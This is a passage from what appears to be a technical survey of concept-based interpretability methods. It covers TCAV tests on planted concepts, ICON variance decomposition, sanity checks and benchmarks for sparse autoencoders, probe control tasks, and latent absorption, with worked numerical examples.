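Kim and colleagues ran such a test in their original paper. They wrote captions at the bottom of pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then trained four networks on versions of the data with different amounts of caption noise. With no noise, every picture of a cab had the caption "cab". At 30% noise, each caption had a 30% chance of being a random word, such as "rabbit".

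A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. To estimate which, Kim and colleagues measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions. Low accuracy meant that the network had depended on the caption. They then computed one CAV from each class's pictures and another from captions surrounded by randomly shuffled pixels.

The TCAV scores followed the accuracies. All four networks recognised cabs well without captions, and the picture concept scored high for cabs in all four. For cucumbers, both the accuracy without captions and the score of the picture concept rose with the noise level.

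Kim and colleagues call this reference approximate, and it can mislead. Suppose a network separates cabs from cucumbers by the sign of

score = picture + 3 × caption

where each term is +1 for a cab and −1 for a cucumber, and the caption term is 0 if there is no caption. Without captions the network is always right, so the test suggests that it relies on the picture. But a cab with the caption "cucumber" scores 1 − 3 = −2, so the caption wins whenever the two disagree. Accuracy on pictures with wrong captions would reveal this. Four networks are also enough to show a trend but too few to say how often TCAV goes wrong.

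Kim and colleagues also asked 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to answer the same question from saliency maps. Each person judged one network, trained with either 0% or 100% caption noise, and completed six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two kinds of saliency map. In each task, they saw four pictures with their saliency maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network.

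People shown saliency maps chose the right concept 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The study is good evidence that people struggle to identify the right concept from saliency maps, but it doesn't show that they would do better with TCAV, because the participants never saw TCAV scores.

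### Red triangles

Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, the synthetic set of coloured and textured shapes, to control which concepts occur together. Each picture shows four objects, and the classes are combinations such as "striped triangles". A picture with a striped square and a plain triangle but no striped triangle doesn't belong to that class, so an accurate network has to keep track of which object has which property.

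They used Elements to study entanglement, which they define as follows. The CAV v₁ of one concept is entangled with a second concept if

a₊ · v₁ > a₋ · v₁

for every activation a₊ of a picture with the second concept and every activation a₋ of a picture without it. A single exception would break this condition, so in practice they compare the average cosine similarity between the CAVs of the two concepts.

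One experiment compared networks trained on three versions of the data. When all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally likely, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. When only triangles could be red, but triangles could also be green or blue, the similarity between the two CAVs was slightly positive. When every triangle was red and every red object was a triangle, they were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for the same concept. The similarities between colour CAVs were negative, so moving along "red" partly means moving away from "blue" and "green".

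The association also appeared in the TCAV scores. For the class "striped triangles", only "striped" and "triangle" scored high in the network trained on the unaltered data. In the network trained on data where only triangles could be red, "red" scored high too. Yet this network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network probably doesn't use red for this class and that the high score is misleading.

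Perfect accuracy shows that the network doesn't need red, but red could still have a small effect. Suppose the logit is 10 if a striped triangle is present and 0 otherwise, plus 0.1 if anything is red, minus 5. This network makes no mistakes, but adding red always raises the logit, and a perfect "red" direction would have a TCAV score of 1. Such an effect would make sense, because every red object in these data is a triangle. Changing the colour of one object and measuring the logit would test for it more directly.

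Some of the entanglement may also come from the concept set. Each picture for "red" shows four red objects, in shapes that occur in the data. If only triangles can be red, all four objects are triangles, and a CAV trained on these pictures would respond to triangles even if the network represented colour and shape in perpendicular directions. Pictures of red squares and circles could separate the two explanations, although the network would never have seen such objects in training.

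Elements also has classes that depend on position, and for these the CAVs for stripes on the left and stripes on the right gave different scores, as they should. A CAV, like the activation, has a list of numbers for each position in the layer's grid, and Nicolson and colleagues use this to see which part of a picture a CAV depends on. They treat the CAV's list at each position as a vector and call its length the spatial norm, which limits how much that position can add to the sensitivity. For example, if the grid has a left and a right position with two numbers at each, the CAV (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) has a spatial norm of 1 on the left and 0 on the right, so the right half of the gradient cannot affect the sensitivity.

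The norms were nearly uniform when the concept could appear anywhere in the picture, and concentrated on one side when it appeared only on that side. The uniform pattern is an average over many CAVs, so a single CAV may still have larger norms on one side by chance. An analyst can plot the norms for any image classifier that keeps such a grid, without knowing how the classifier works. Nicolson and colleagues did this for a ResNet-50 after greying out parts of the concept pictures.

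### Birds with one defining part

Pahde and colleagues compared classifier directions with mean differences using planted concepts. Their images came from FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds with interchangeable parts. They defined each of ten classes by one part, such as a particular beak or pair of wings, and chose all other parts at random. An accurate network has to use the defining part, so the TCAV score for that part should be far from 0.5. They averaged |TCAV score − 0.5|, which can be at most 0.5, over the ten classes.

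The mean-difference direction reached 0.5 in the last convolutional layers of VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, another image classifier. Directions from four kinds of linear classifier did not reach 0.5 in either network. For one class defined by its wings, the classifier direction in VGG16 gave a negative sensitivity because noise from the rest of the picture outweighed the wings' positive contribution.

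The measure does not account for the sign, so a direction that points exactly away from the wings could have a TCAV score of 0 and would then get the same full marks as a correct direction with a score of 1.

In a third network, ResNet-18, every method reached 0.5, but this may be weak evidence about the directions. Only an average and a weighted sum follow the last block of a ResNet. If the activations came from there, any direction, even a random one, would score 0 or 1. Pahde and colleagues note that the directions did not locate the parts well in this network.

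Pahde and colleagues' two-dimensional test avoids both problems. They set the model's weights themselves, so the correct sensitivity is known. The model is a weighted sum with weights (1, −1), and the concept moves inputs along (1, 1), which gives a sensitivity of 1 − 1 = 0. They then added unrelated variation and rotated it through 180 degrees. The mean difference gave a sensitivity of zero at every angle, while the result for the classifier direction depended on the angle. However, the unrelated variation was independent of the concept, which is the condition under which the mean difference should work.

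### Dividing up a layer's variance

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues argue in *ICON decomposition* (2026) that probes and CAVs produce false alarms because they treat each concept separately. Their method, ICON, considers all the labelled concepts and the outcome that the model predicts together, and estimates how much of the variance in a layer's activations each of them explains.

Let H be a table with one row per picture and one column per entry of the activation. Let C be a table with the same rows and one column per concept, plus one for the outcome. After rescaling every column to mean 0 and variance 1, the analyst proceeds as follows:

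1. Find weights u and v, each of length 1, that make the covariance between Hu and Cv as large as possible. Hu is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, and Cv is a weighted sum of the labels.
2. Rank the labels by their squared weights in v. Add them one at a time to a regression that predicts Hu, and record how much extra variance each label explains.
3. Regress each column of H on Hu, and collect the slopes in a vector γ. Multiplying by ‖γ‖² converts variance in Hu into variance in the whole layer.
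4. Subtract what Hu explains from H and what Cv explains from C, then start again. Stop when a new pair accounts for less than 1% of the total squared covariance.

The share of label k is then

share of k = Σᵢ ‖γᵢ‖² × (extra variance explained by k in round i) / (total variance of H)

Whatever the labels do not explain forms a separate share, so all the shares add up to 1.

The ranking in step 2 suppresses false alarms. Suppose a layer has a single number, equal to concept c₁. Another concept, c₂, has a correlation of 0.6 with c₁ but no effect on the layer. A regression on c₂ alone explains 0.6² = 36% of the layer's variance. In ICON, c₁ enters first and explains all of the variance, so none is attributed to c₂.

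The same rule can understate a concept that matters. If the layer's number is c₁ + 0.8c₂, with the same correlation, the rule enters c₁ first and assigns it 84% of the variance, leaving 16% for c₂. It could also assign most of a real shortcut's share to the outcome if the two are closely correlated. Data alone don't determine how to divide variance that two concepts share, and Rane and colleagues describe their rule as a convention.

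Researchers built a test with known answers by generating small pictures of coloured shapes and 100 concepts. Only 15 concepts affected the pictures, and two of those also affected the outcome, so a network could use them as shortcuts. Another 60 were merely correlated with one of the 15. The researchers trained 90 networks and gave each method labels for 30 concepts on 500 pictures.

The reference was the share of a layer's variance caused by changing each concept in the simulator. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between estimated and true shares, so an error of 0.2 means a method assigned 20% of the total importance to the wrong concepts.

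| Layer | ICON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier hidden layer | 0.34 | 0.52 (separate regression for each concept) |
| Last hidden layer | 0.22 | 0.39 (loss of fit when one concept is left out) |
| Output logit | 0.15 | 0.14 (loss of fit when one concept is left out) |

ICON was also much less affected by misleading correlations. As the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance assigned to the irrelevant ones grew by a factor of 8 to 12 with linear probes, but by at most 1.2 with ICON.

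However, the choice of reference favours ICON over CAVs. The reference is a concept's share of a layer's variance, which is different from its influence on the output. In the earlier hidden layer, 72–84% of the "true" importance belonged to concepts that were visible in the pictures but irrelevant to the prediction, compared with 1–2% at the logit. In one set of networks, the two shortcuts together had about 16% of the importance in the earlier layer and 98% at the logit. A method that correctly reported influence on the output would therefore have an error of about 0.8 in the earlier layer, more than twice ICON's. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the errors of probes and CAVs partly reflect a difference in scale.

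The methods named in the table also estimate shares of variance, so this objection does not apply to them. ICON's lead over them in the hidden layers is real, but it had no lead at the logit, where the layer's variance is the output's variance.

Shares of variance also depend on how common a concept is. An artefact that raises the logit by 5 in 1% of pictures adds 25 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.25 to the logit's variance. A concept that raises it by 1 in half the pictures adds 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The two get nearly equal shares, although the artefact has five times the effect on each picture that contains it and could reverse a diagnosis.

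### An artefact the network never saw

Rane and colleagues also planted an artefact, a microscope lens, in real photographs of skin lesions. They put it in between 0% and 90% of the melanoma pictures and trained a VGG16 network on each version. As the networks came to rely more on the lens, the share ICON gave it in the output logits rose from about 0 to 43% of the variance that the labels explained. In the two networks shown in detail, the labels left unexplained about 80% or more of the variance in each hidden layer and about half of the variance in the logits.

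The harder test used the network trained without any lenses. Rane and colleagues analysed it with sets of pictures in which the correlation between the lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the lens less than 1% in the last two layers every time. The linear probe's figure rose to as much as 12%, and the figures for classifier CAVs and mean-difference CAVs were high and erratic. A similar test used timestamps, which none of the networks had seen in training. Mean-difference CAVs gave about 9%, classifier CAVs gave between 0.5% and 11%, and ICON again gave less than 1%.

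The mean difference produces false alarms because it includes the directions of whatever accompanies the concept. If most lenses appear on melanomas, the mean difference for lenses includes the melanoma direction, to which a melanoma detector is sensitive.

The size of the CAVs' failure is less certain, for two reasons. First, Rane and colleagues assume the correct answer is zero because the network cannot have learned a shortcut from something it never saw. But it may still respond to a lens, perhaps because the dark rim resembles something it did learn about. Comparing its logits for the same pictures with and without a lens would show how large that response is. Second, the last two layers are a poor place to judge TCAV, because a single CAV can only score 0 or 1 in a layer with no non-linear step after it. Nicolson and colleagues avoid such layers for this reason.

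ICON is therefore most useful for narrowing down a long list of correlated concepts. Rane and colleagues recommend following it with targeted tests, because ICON measures activations without changing them.

### Sparse autoencoders and invented activations

Testing whether an SAE finds the right directions doesn't require a trained model at all. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions fᵢ in a space of 100 dimensions and generated activations as

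a = Σᵢ bᵢcᵢfᵢ

where bᵢ is 1 if direction i is present and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is its strength. About 20 directions were present at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so its settings matched the data exactly. They then compared each true direction with the most similar decoder direction.

The tests covered TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. A BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest latent values across a whole batch of inputs, so the number of active latents can differ between inputs. A Matryoshka SAE reconstructs the activation several times, using only its first few latents, then a larger group, and so on.

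| Type of SAE | True directions found, all equally common | True directions found, some much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

The three types that found almost nothing in the first case still reconstructed about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions matched a decoder direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When frequencies varied, all four types reconstructed about 71% of the variance but found almost only the most common directions. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its fixed limit for every input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

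The low percentages in the second case seem less dramatic when directions are weighted by how often they appear. The most common directions appeared about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 9% of directions account for about 59% of all appearances, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. TopK therefore found nearly all the directions that occur regularly. An SAE could still miss a rare but dangerous concept that an auditor is looking for, because representing it improves reconstruction very little.

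The directions in this test were also unusually crowded. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a typical direction and its nearest neighbour have a cosine similarity of about 0.35, ignoring the sign. The figure is 0.15 in *SynthSAEBench*, which has 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions. The paper estimates that a billion concepts in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would be equally crowded. The benchmark also copies more properties of real data. Some concepts tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies, so that "golden retriever" can be present only if "dog" is. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because an SAE for a real language model probably has fewer latents than the model has concepts.

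*SynthSAEBench* is meant as a minimum requirement. Its activations are sums of directions, as SAEs assume, so a type of SAE that fails on them will probably fail on a real model too. This argument is reasonable if the artificial data are no harder than real activations in other respects, which is doubtful for the crowded test with 100 dimensions.

None of the five types of SAE tested on *SynthSAEBench* was perfect. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true directions best despite reconstructing the activations poorly. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose one latent at a time and subtract its contribution before choosing the next, improved the reconstruction by exploiting the overlap between directions, without learning the true ones. Earlier tests on language models had found the same contrast, with Matryoshka SAEs doing better on practical tasks and matching-pursuit SAEs doing better on reconstruction.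 This agreement is some evidence that the artificial data resemble real activations in relevant ways.

Researchers can also use known directions to test benchmarks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) adds four controls to a set of trained SAEs. One has the true directions and returns the true strengths, two have random weights, and one has its decoder directions shuffled. If the shuffled SAE scores about as high on a benchmark as the one with the true directions, a good score on that benchmark is weak evidence that the latents represent the right concepts.

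### From planted concepts to natural ones

Failures on planted concepts generalise more readily than successes. A single network in which "red" gets a misleading score shows that such scores can mislead, and the cause is not specific to triangles. A success shows only that a method works for concepts like the planted ones, which tend to be easy. A timestamp, for example, looks much the same in every picture, and the experimenter knows exactly which pictures have one.

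*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes how networks prefer simple features, such as watermarks and background textures, when several features predict the class. A network may therefore represent a planted artefact more clearly than features such as irregular streaks in a skin lesion, which linear classifiers could barely detect. Delzer and Bender also found that a lack of labels hinders many methods for removing shortcuts. Labelling by hand is often impractical, and the automatic tool they tried had trouble with complex features and very small groups.

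Controlling the data doesn't fully determine what a network learns. If a class of birds differs from the others only in its wings, the network might use the wings' colour, their outline or the shadow they cast on the body. All of these would give the same accuracy, but if the network used only colour, "wings" would be too broad a name for what it learned. Experimenters can remove the uncertainty by setting the weights themselves, but the resulting network is much less like a trained one.

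The synthetic tests of SAEs avoid this problem by assuming that a list of true directions exists. They show that training an SAE doesn't guarantee finding such directions, but they cannot show that a real model has them. Bhalla and colleagues found curved arrangements in Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that at least some of its concepts take another form.

Rane and colleagues planted an artefact in real photographs, which is a useful compromise because the experimenter controls one concept and leaves the rest of the data natural. An analyst could do the same before an audit, using one artefact that the network had the chance to learn and another that it never saw. The first would show how often a method misses a shortcut, and the second how often it raises a false alarm. This requires retraining the network, so the error rates would strictly apply to a model similar to the one under audit, not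 to that model itself.

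## How well probes and latents detect labelled concepts

Researchers know the right answers for concepts they plant, but they have to plant each one. They can test many more concepts on natural texts and pictures that already have labels, by measuring how accurately a linear probe or an SAE latent picks out the labelled examples. A perfect score shows that the concept can be decoded from the model's activations, but the model may not use it.

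### How much of the accuracy comes from the probe

A probe can score well because the activations encode the concept, or because the probe itself has learned the task from the training labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to distinguish the two. They studied part-of-speech tagging, where a probe labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on, and added a control task with the same inputs but meaningless labels. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one fixed, random tag, so "dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence. A probe can learn such labels only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

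Suppose a text uses 100 words equally often, and every occurrence is either a noun or a verb. Eighty of the words always have the same part of speech, and the other twenty, such as "run", are nouns half the time. A probe that only memorises words gets 80 + 10 = 90% right on the real task and 100% on the control task, so its selectivity is −10. A probe that responds only to a word's grammatical role gets 100% on the real task but little more than 50% on the control task, so its selectivity is nearly 50. The probes differ by only ten points in accuracy on the real task, even though the first does not detect grammar.

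Hewitt and Liang found a similar contrast on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, with 45 possible tags:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network was only slightly more accurate than the linear probe, but it could memorise far more. Linear probes are the safer choice, though they also memorised a lot, reaching 71% accuracy on meaningless labels.

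Linear probes for part of speech were slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify individual words more easily from the first layer, because it is nearer the input, and that they use word identity as a shortcut to the part of speech.

The later study *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn the control task. Its prompt-based probe reached 74% on a control task, only about 20 points below its accuracy on the real one. By this measure, it was the least selective probe in the study, although another test had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The control labels depend on the word, which a language model's activations usually encode, so high control accuracy may mean that words are easy to read off the activations. Selectivity depends on both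 the probe and the layer, which is also why the same linear probe scored differently on ELMo's two layers.

Researchers still use control tasks, but now randomize the labels in a way that tests for the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether transplanting an activation from a language model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control probes were therefore trained on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes beat them by an average of 0.28 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

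Someone fitting a CAV could run a similar check on photographs from several sources by giving each source a random label and measuring how well a classifier learns the labels. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode a property.

### Probes against latents on 113 tasks

If latents correspond to a model's own concepts, a classifier built from a few of them should need fewer examples than one built from thousands of raw activation values, and be less affected by misleading examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no tasks and mainly the language model Gemma 2 9B. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines, basketball players and ungrammatical sentences.

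The baselines were logistic regression (with and without PCA), nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks, all using the raw activation at the last token of each text. For an SAE probe, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression to them.

The study tested whether SAE probes would help a practitioner who already had the five baselines. For each task, the researchers chose the method with the best AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. An extra option can lower test performance because validation scores are noisy. If an SAE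 probe scores 0.91 in validation and logistic regression scores 0.90, the practitioner picks the SAE probe, even if it then scores 0.88 on the test data while logistic regression stays at 0.90.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested harder settings, where latents had the best chance to help. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, and varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. SAE probes were selected for up to 40 tasks in these settings but brought no meaningful average gain. They also flipped up to half of the training labels. Since this corrupts the validation labels too, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did no better. On eight tasks whose test examples differed in kind from the training examples, for instance by being in another language, SAE probes often generalised worse.

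Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset, using each latent's maximum activation over all the tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same method on 60 of their datasets, the share of tasks where SAE probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also combine information from all the tokens, using learned weights, so much of the apparent advantage had come from giving the SAE probes more of the text than the baselines.

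An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can make the activation's information easier to use but cannot add to it. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even knowing a model's true concepts might make probing only slightly easier. Their result is therefore strong evidence against choosing SAE probes as detectors, but much weaker evidence that the latents are not real concepts.

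In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result for probes that detect harmful intent in users' messages to a language model. The important test used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) of kinds absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, and SAE probes did worse. The team cited this result and parallel work when it made basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

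### Why a latent misses cases of its own concept

One of the 113 tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent did this almost perfectly in English (AUC 0.99), but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French texts. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried the phrase in 15 other languages. The latent responded most strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one, so "living room" was too broad a name for it.

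This may be a case of splitting, where several latents share a concept and each covers part of it. Suppose 100 pictures show dogs, and one latent is active on 50 of them and a second on the other 50. If neither is active on any other picture, each has a precision of 100% but a recall of 50%. The usual summary of precision and recall is the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.67 for either latent alone and 1 for the two together.

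Absorption is harder to notice. A latent for a general concept stops responding to certain cases because a more specific latent has taken them over. The sparsity penalty encourages this, as a layer with two numbers shows. Let every dog add (1, 0) to the activation, and let a golden retriever add a further (0, 1) for its breed. An ordinary dog then has the activation (1, 0) and a golden retriever has (1, 1). Two dictionaries can both reconstruct these activations exactly:

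| Decoder directions | Latents active for an ordinary dog | Latents active for a golden retriever |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog" (1, 0) and "retriever" (0, 1) | Dog = 1 | Dog = 1, retriever = 1 |
| "Dog" (1, 0) and "retriever" (0.71, 0.71) | Dog = 1 | Retriever = 1.41 |

For golden retrievers, the first dictionary uses two latents whose values total 2, while the second uses one latent with a value of 1.41. The second therefore has a lower penalty whether the penalty counts active latents or adds up their values, and in a TopK SAE it leaves room for another latent to be active. A linear encoder can produce the second dictionary's values, with the direction (1, −1) giving the "dog" latent a value of 1 for ordinary dogs and 0 for golden retrievers.

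If golden retrievers make up a tenth of the dogs, this latent has perfect precision and 90% recall. An analyst who looks at its strongest examples will see only dogs, but anyone who uses it to detect dogs will miss every golden retriever. A linear probe with weights (1, 0) detects all the golden retrievers.

In this example, the decoder direction of the "dog" latent is still exactly the dog direction, so an analyst could correctly measure sensitivity along it even though the latent is an unreliable detector.

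### Matching latents to annotated pictures

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tried to measure how well latents match human-labelled concepts, while allowing for one concept to be split across several latents. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on activations of the image models CLIP and DINOv2. The image sets included pictures of birds labelled with 312 attributes, such as "striped breast", and COCO, which has everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object.

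For each attribute, Klotz and colleagues' algorithm first selects the latent that is active on the set of pictures that best matches the labelled ones. It sets those pictures aside, adds the latent that best matches the remaining labelled pictures, and repeats until the F1 score stops rising or the group reaches a set size, usually three latents. The group counts as active if any of its latents is active. A large dictionary will contain some good matches by chance, so they subtract the score of an SAE with random weights.

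Groups of latents matched the labels better than single latents for every type of SAE. When the limit was 20 latents, about half of the bird attributes ended up with more than five. Some of those latents may fit noise, because the algorithm adds any latent that raises F1, however slightly. No SAE came close to the performance of linear probes trained on the same activations with the same labels.

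The "any member" rule works for a concept that has split into kinds, such as breeds of dog, but not for the example Klotz and colleagues use to explain splitting, in which one latent responds to stripes and another to bellies. A striped belly needs both features in the same place, while a group that is active for either would also pick out plain bellies and striped wings. Part of the gap between latents and probes may therefore come from the matching rule.

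Latents can also match a label because of something that usually accompanies it. One latent matched to "sports ball" responded most strongly to tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute at a time, for example turning a solid breast into a spotted one, or to remove one kind of object from a scene. After filtering out failed edits they had 2,933 pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of scenes. Their score is

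score = (change in how often the added attribute's group is active) − (the same change for the removed attribute's group)

If the share of pictures in which the "spotted" group is active rises from 10% to 60%, and the share for the "solid" group falls from 70% to 40%, the score is 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8. The highest possible score is 2, or 1 for the scenes, where nothing is added.

The two tests could disagree. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's activations of the bird pictures, larger dictionaries matched the labels better up to 2,048 latents, but the score on edited pictures peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. The fall was milder for DINOv2. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, but that advice may not apply to the much larger SAEs that researchers train on language models. On the bird pictures, some types of SAE reconstructed unseen activations worse as the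 dictionary grew, which suggests that there were too few pictures for so many latents.

Groups matched to unedited attributes still switched on or off in about 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. Klotz and colleagues call this low, but for birds roughly one unrelated group in five reacted to each edit. The generator probably caused some of these reactions, since people who inspected a sample of the bird edits that had passed the automatic check rejected about a tenth of them.

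Editing a picture gives better evidence than a correlation, because it shows that the latent responds when the attribute changes. But the experiment measured only this response, not what CLIP or DINOv2 then did with the information.

### Which activations to trust

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, processes a text or picture as a series of tokens, each with its own activation. In a picture, the tokens are small patches. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) found in *The SuperActivator Mechanism* that most tokens showing a concept do not stand out along its direction. They scored each token by the dot product of its activation with the concept direction. Even at the best layers, only about 40% of tokens inside the region labelled with the concept scored higher than 98% of tokens from examples without it.

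The few highest token scores were much more reliable, and most pictures of a concept had at least one. Goldberg and colleagues therefore count a concept as present if any token's score exceeds a threshold. With linear classifier directions in Llama 3.2 11B Vision, this method had an F1 score of 0.83 on COCO, compared with 0.67 for averaging over all tokens and 0.69 for asking the model whether the concept was there. On texts labelled with emotions, it scored 0.45, compared with 0.35 for the best alternative. Detection was usually most accurate when the threshold admitted only the highest-scoring 5–10% of tokens belonging to the concept. Lower thresholds produced too many false alarms.

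They trace the pattern to attention, the operation by which a transformer's tokens take in information from one another. Suppose part of a layer (an attention head) both reads and writes along the concept direction. A token with score sᵢ then gets the new score

sᵢ + λ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ sⱼ

where the weights αᵢⱼ are proportional to exp(γ sᵢ sⱼ) and add up to 1 for each i. Take 98 tokens with a score of 0, one with 1 and one with 2, and let λ = γ = 1. After one step the scores are about 0.03, 1.16 and 2.73. The gap between the top two has grown by 57%, while the gap below them has grown by 13%. The highest-scoring token pays more attention to other high-scoring tokens, including itself, and so gains the most.

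This depends on a few tokens already being ahead, which the theory does not explain. Over many layers, the differences among the top tokens would even out again, but Goldberg and colleagues argue that real models have too few layers for this to happen. In trained models, removing heads of this kind narrowed the gap between the top tokens and the rest more than removing random heads did.

SAE latents were an exception because the choice of threshold made little difference to how well they detected concepts, though they were still competitive. The sparsity penalty had probably already removed most of their weak activations.

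High activations are a less reliable guide to naming a latent. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 name latents of image models from example pictures, then tested whether it could use the names to predict which new pictures would activate the latents. On synthetic faces, strongly activating examples gave the best names. On tissue slides and satellite pictures, the most strongly activating examples gave worse names than a sample from the upper half of the active range. One latent for pale staining responded most strongly to empty slides, which contain little stain but don't show what pale tissue looks like.

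The best names for latents had F1 scores of about 67–71%, where guessing would give 50%. The true labels of linear probes trained on labelled facial attributes scored 88%. Even a good name therefore describes a latent less accurately than a label describes a probe.

### Latents from untrained models

A latent can have an accurate name without reflecting anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models of several sizes and on copies of those models with random weights. A larger language model described 100 sampled latents from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether highlighted words in new texts activated the latent.

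In many settings, the descriptions were about as accurate for the random models as for the trained ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's vector, and accuracy fell to near chance. Unlike the control, the random models turn the same word into similar activations each time, even though they have no knowledge of language. An SAE can therefore learn a latent that is active only on one word, such as "rabbit", which is very easy to describe.

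Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how many different tokens activate a latent. They used entropy, which is 0 bits for a latent that responds to one token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models, it was usually lower and did not rise this way.

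Other studies had found clearer differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues could tell a trained one-layer transformer from a random one by the accuracy of the descriptions, and Heap and colleagues also saw a wider gap in their smallest models. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that useful chess concepts, such as a fork, need not be rare in the way words are, so an SAE has less to find in the input alone.

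These results do not show that latents from trained models are meaningless. Heap and colleagues accept that some clearly reflect learned computation, and suggest that an SAE on a random model may correctly describe the little that the model does, which is to pass on the structure of its input. The objection is to using the average accuracy of descriptions as proof that latents reflect learned computation. The check by Klotz and colleagues does not answer this objection, because they randomised the SAE and left the image model trained. To credit a concept to training, an analyst should run the same procedure on a randomised copy of the model and see whether the concept appears there too.

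### Discovering concepts nobody listed

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most of the negative results come from testing SAEs on the wrong task. In the 113 tasks, as in the AxBench benchmark, the researcher names a concept and then tries to detect it or steer with it. A probe is the obvious tool once the researcher has a name and some examples. SAEs are useful when the researcher hasn't named a concept and wants to know which of an enormous number of concepts predict some outcome.

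A latent that misses some examples can also be useful for discovering hypotheses, even though it would make a poor alarm. Suppose a researcher uses a latent to form the hypothesis that headlines about protests attract more clicks, but absorption makes the latent miss a tenth of such headlines. The researcher can still test the hypothesis by labelling every headline directly for whether it is about protests, without using the latent again.

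Their main example is a method by Movva and colleagues, some of whom also wrote *Position*. It trains an SAE on numerical representations of texts, selects the latents that best predict an outcome such as clicks on a headline or a congressional speaker's party, and has a language model name them. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model for ideas, topic models, counts of short phrases, or the same procedure without the SAE, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. The comparison used the kind of good baselines that Kantamneni and colleagues had called for.

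Peng and colleagues cite several other discoveries made using latents. In data on which chatbot answers people prefer, raters often favoured toxic answers and marked down answers that stressed environmental sustainability. The larger of two OLMo 2 models was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts. Latents in protein models helped identify patterns of amino acids that predict stability under heat.

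If a researcher searched a dictionary of 10,000 latents using a significance threshold of 0.05, about 500 would appear to predict the outcome by chance. Labelling the concept directly guards against this only if the researcher tests the chosen latent on data not used to select it.

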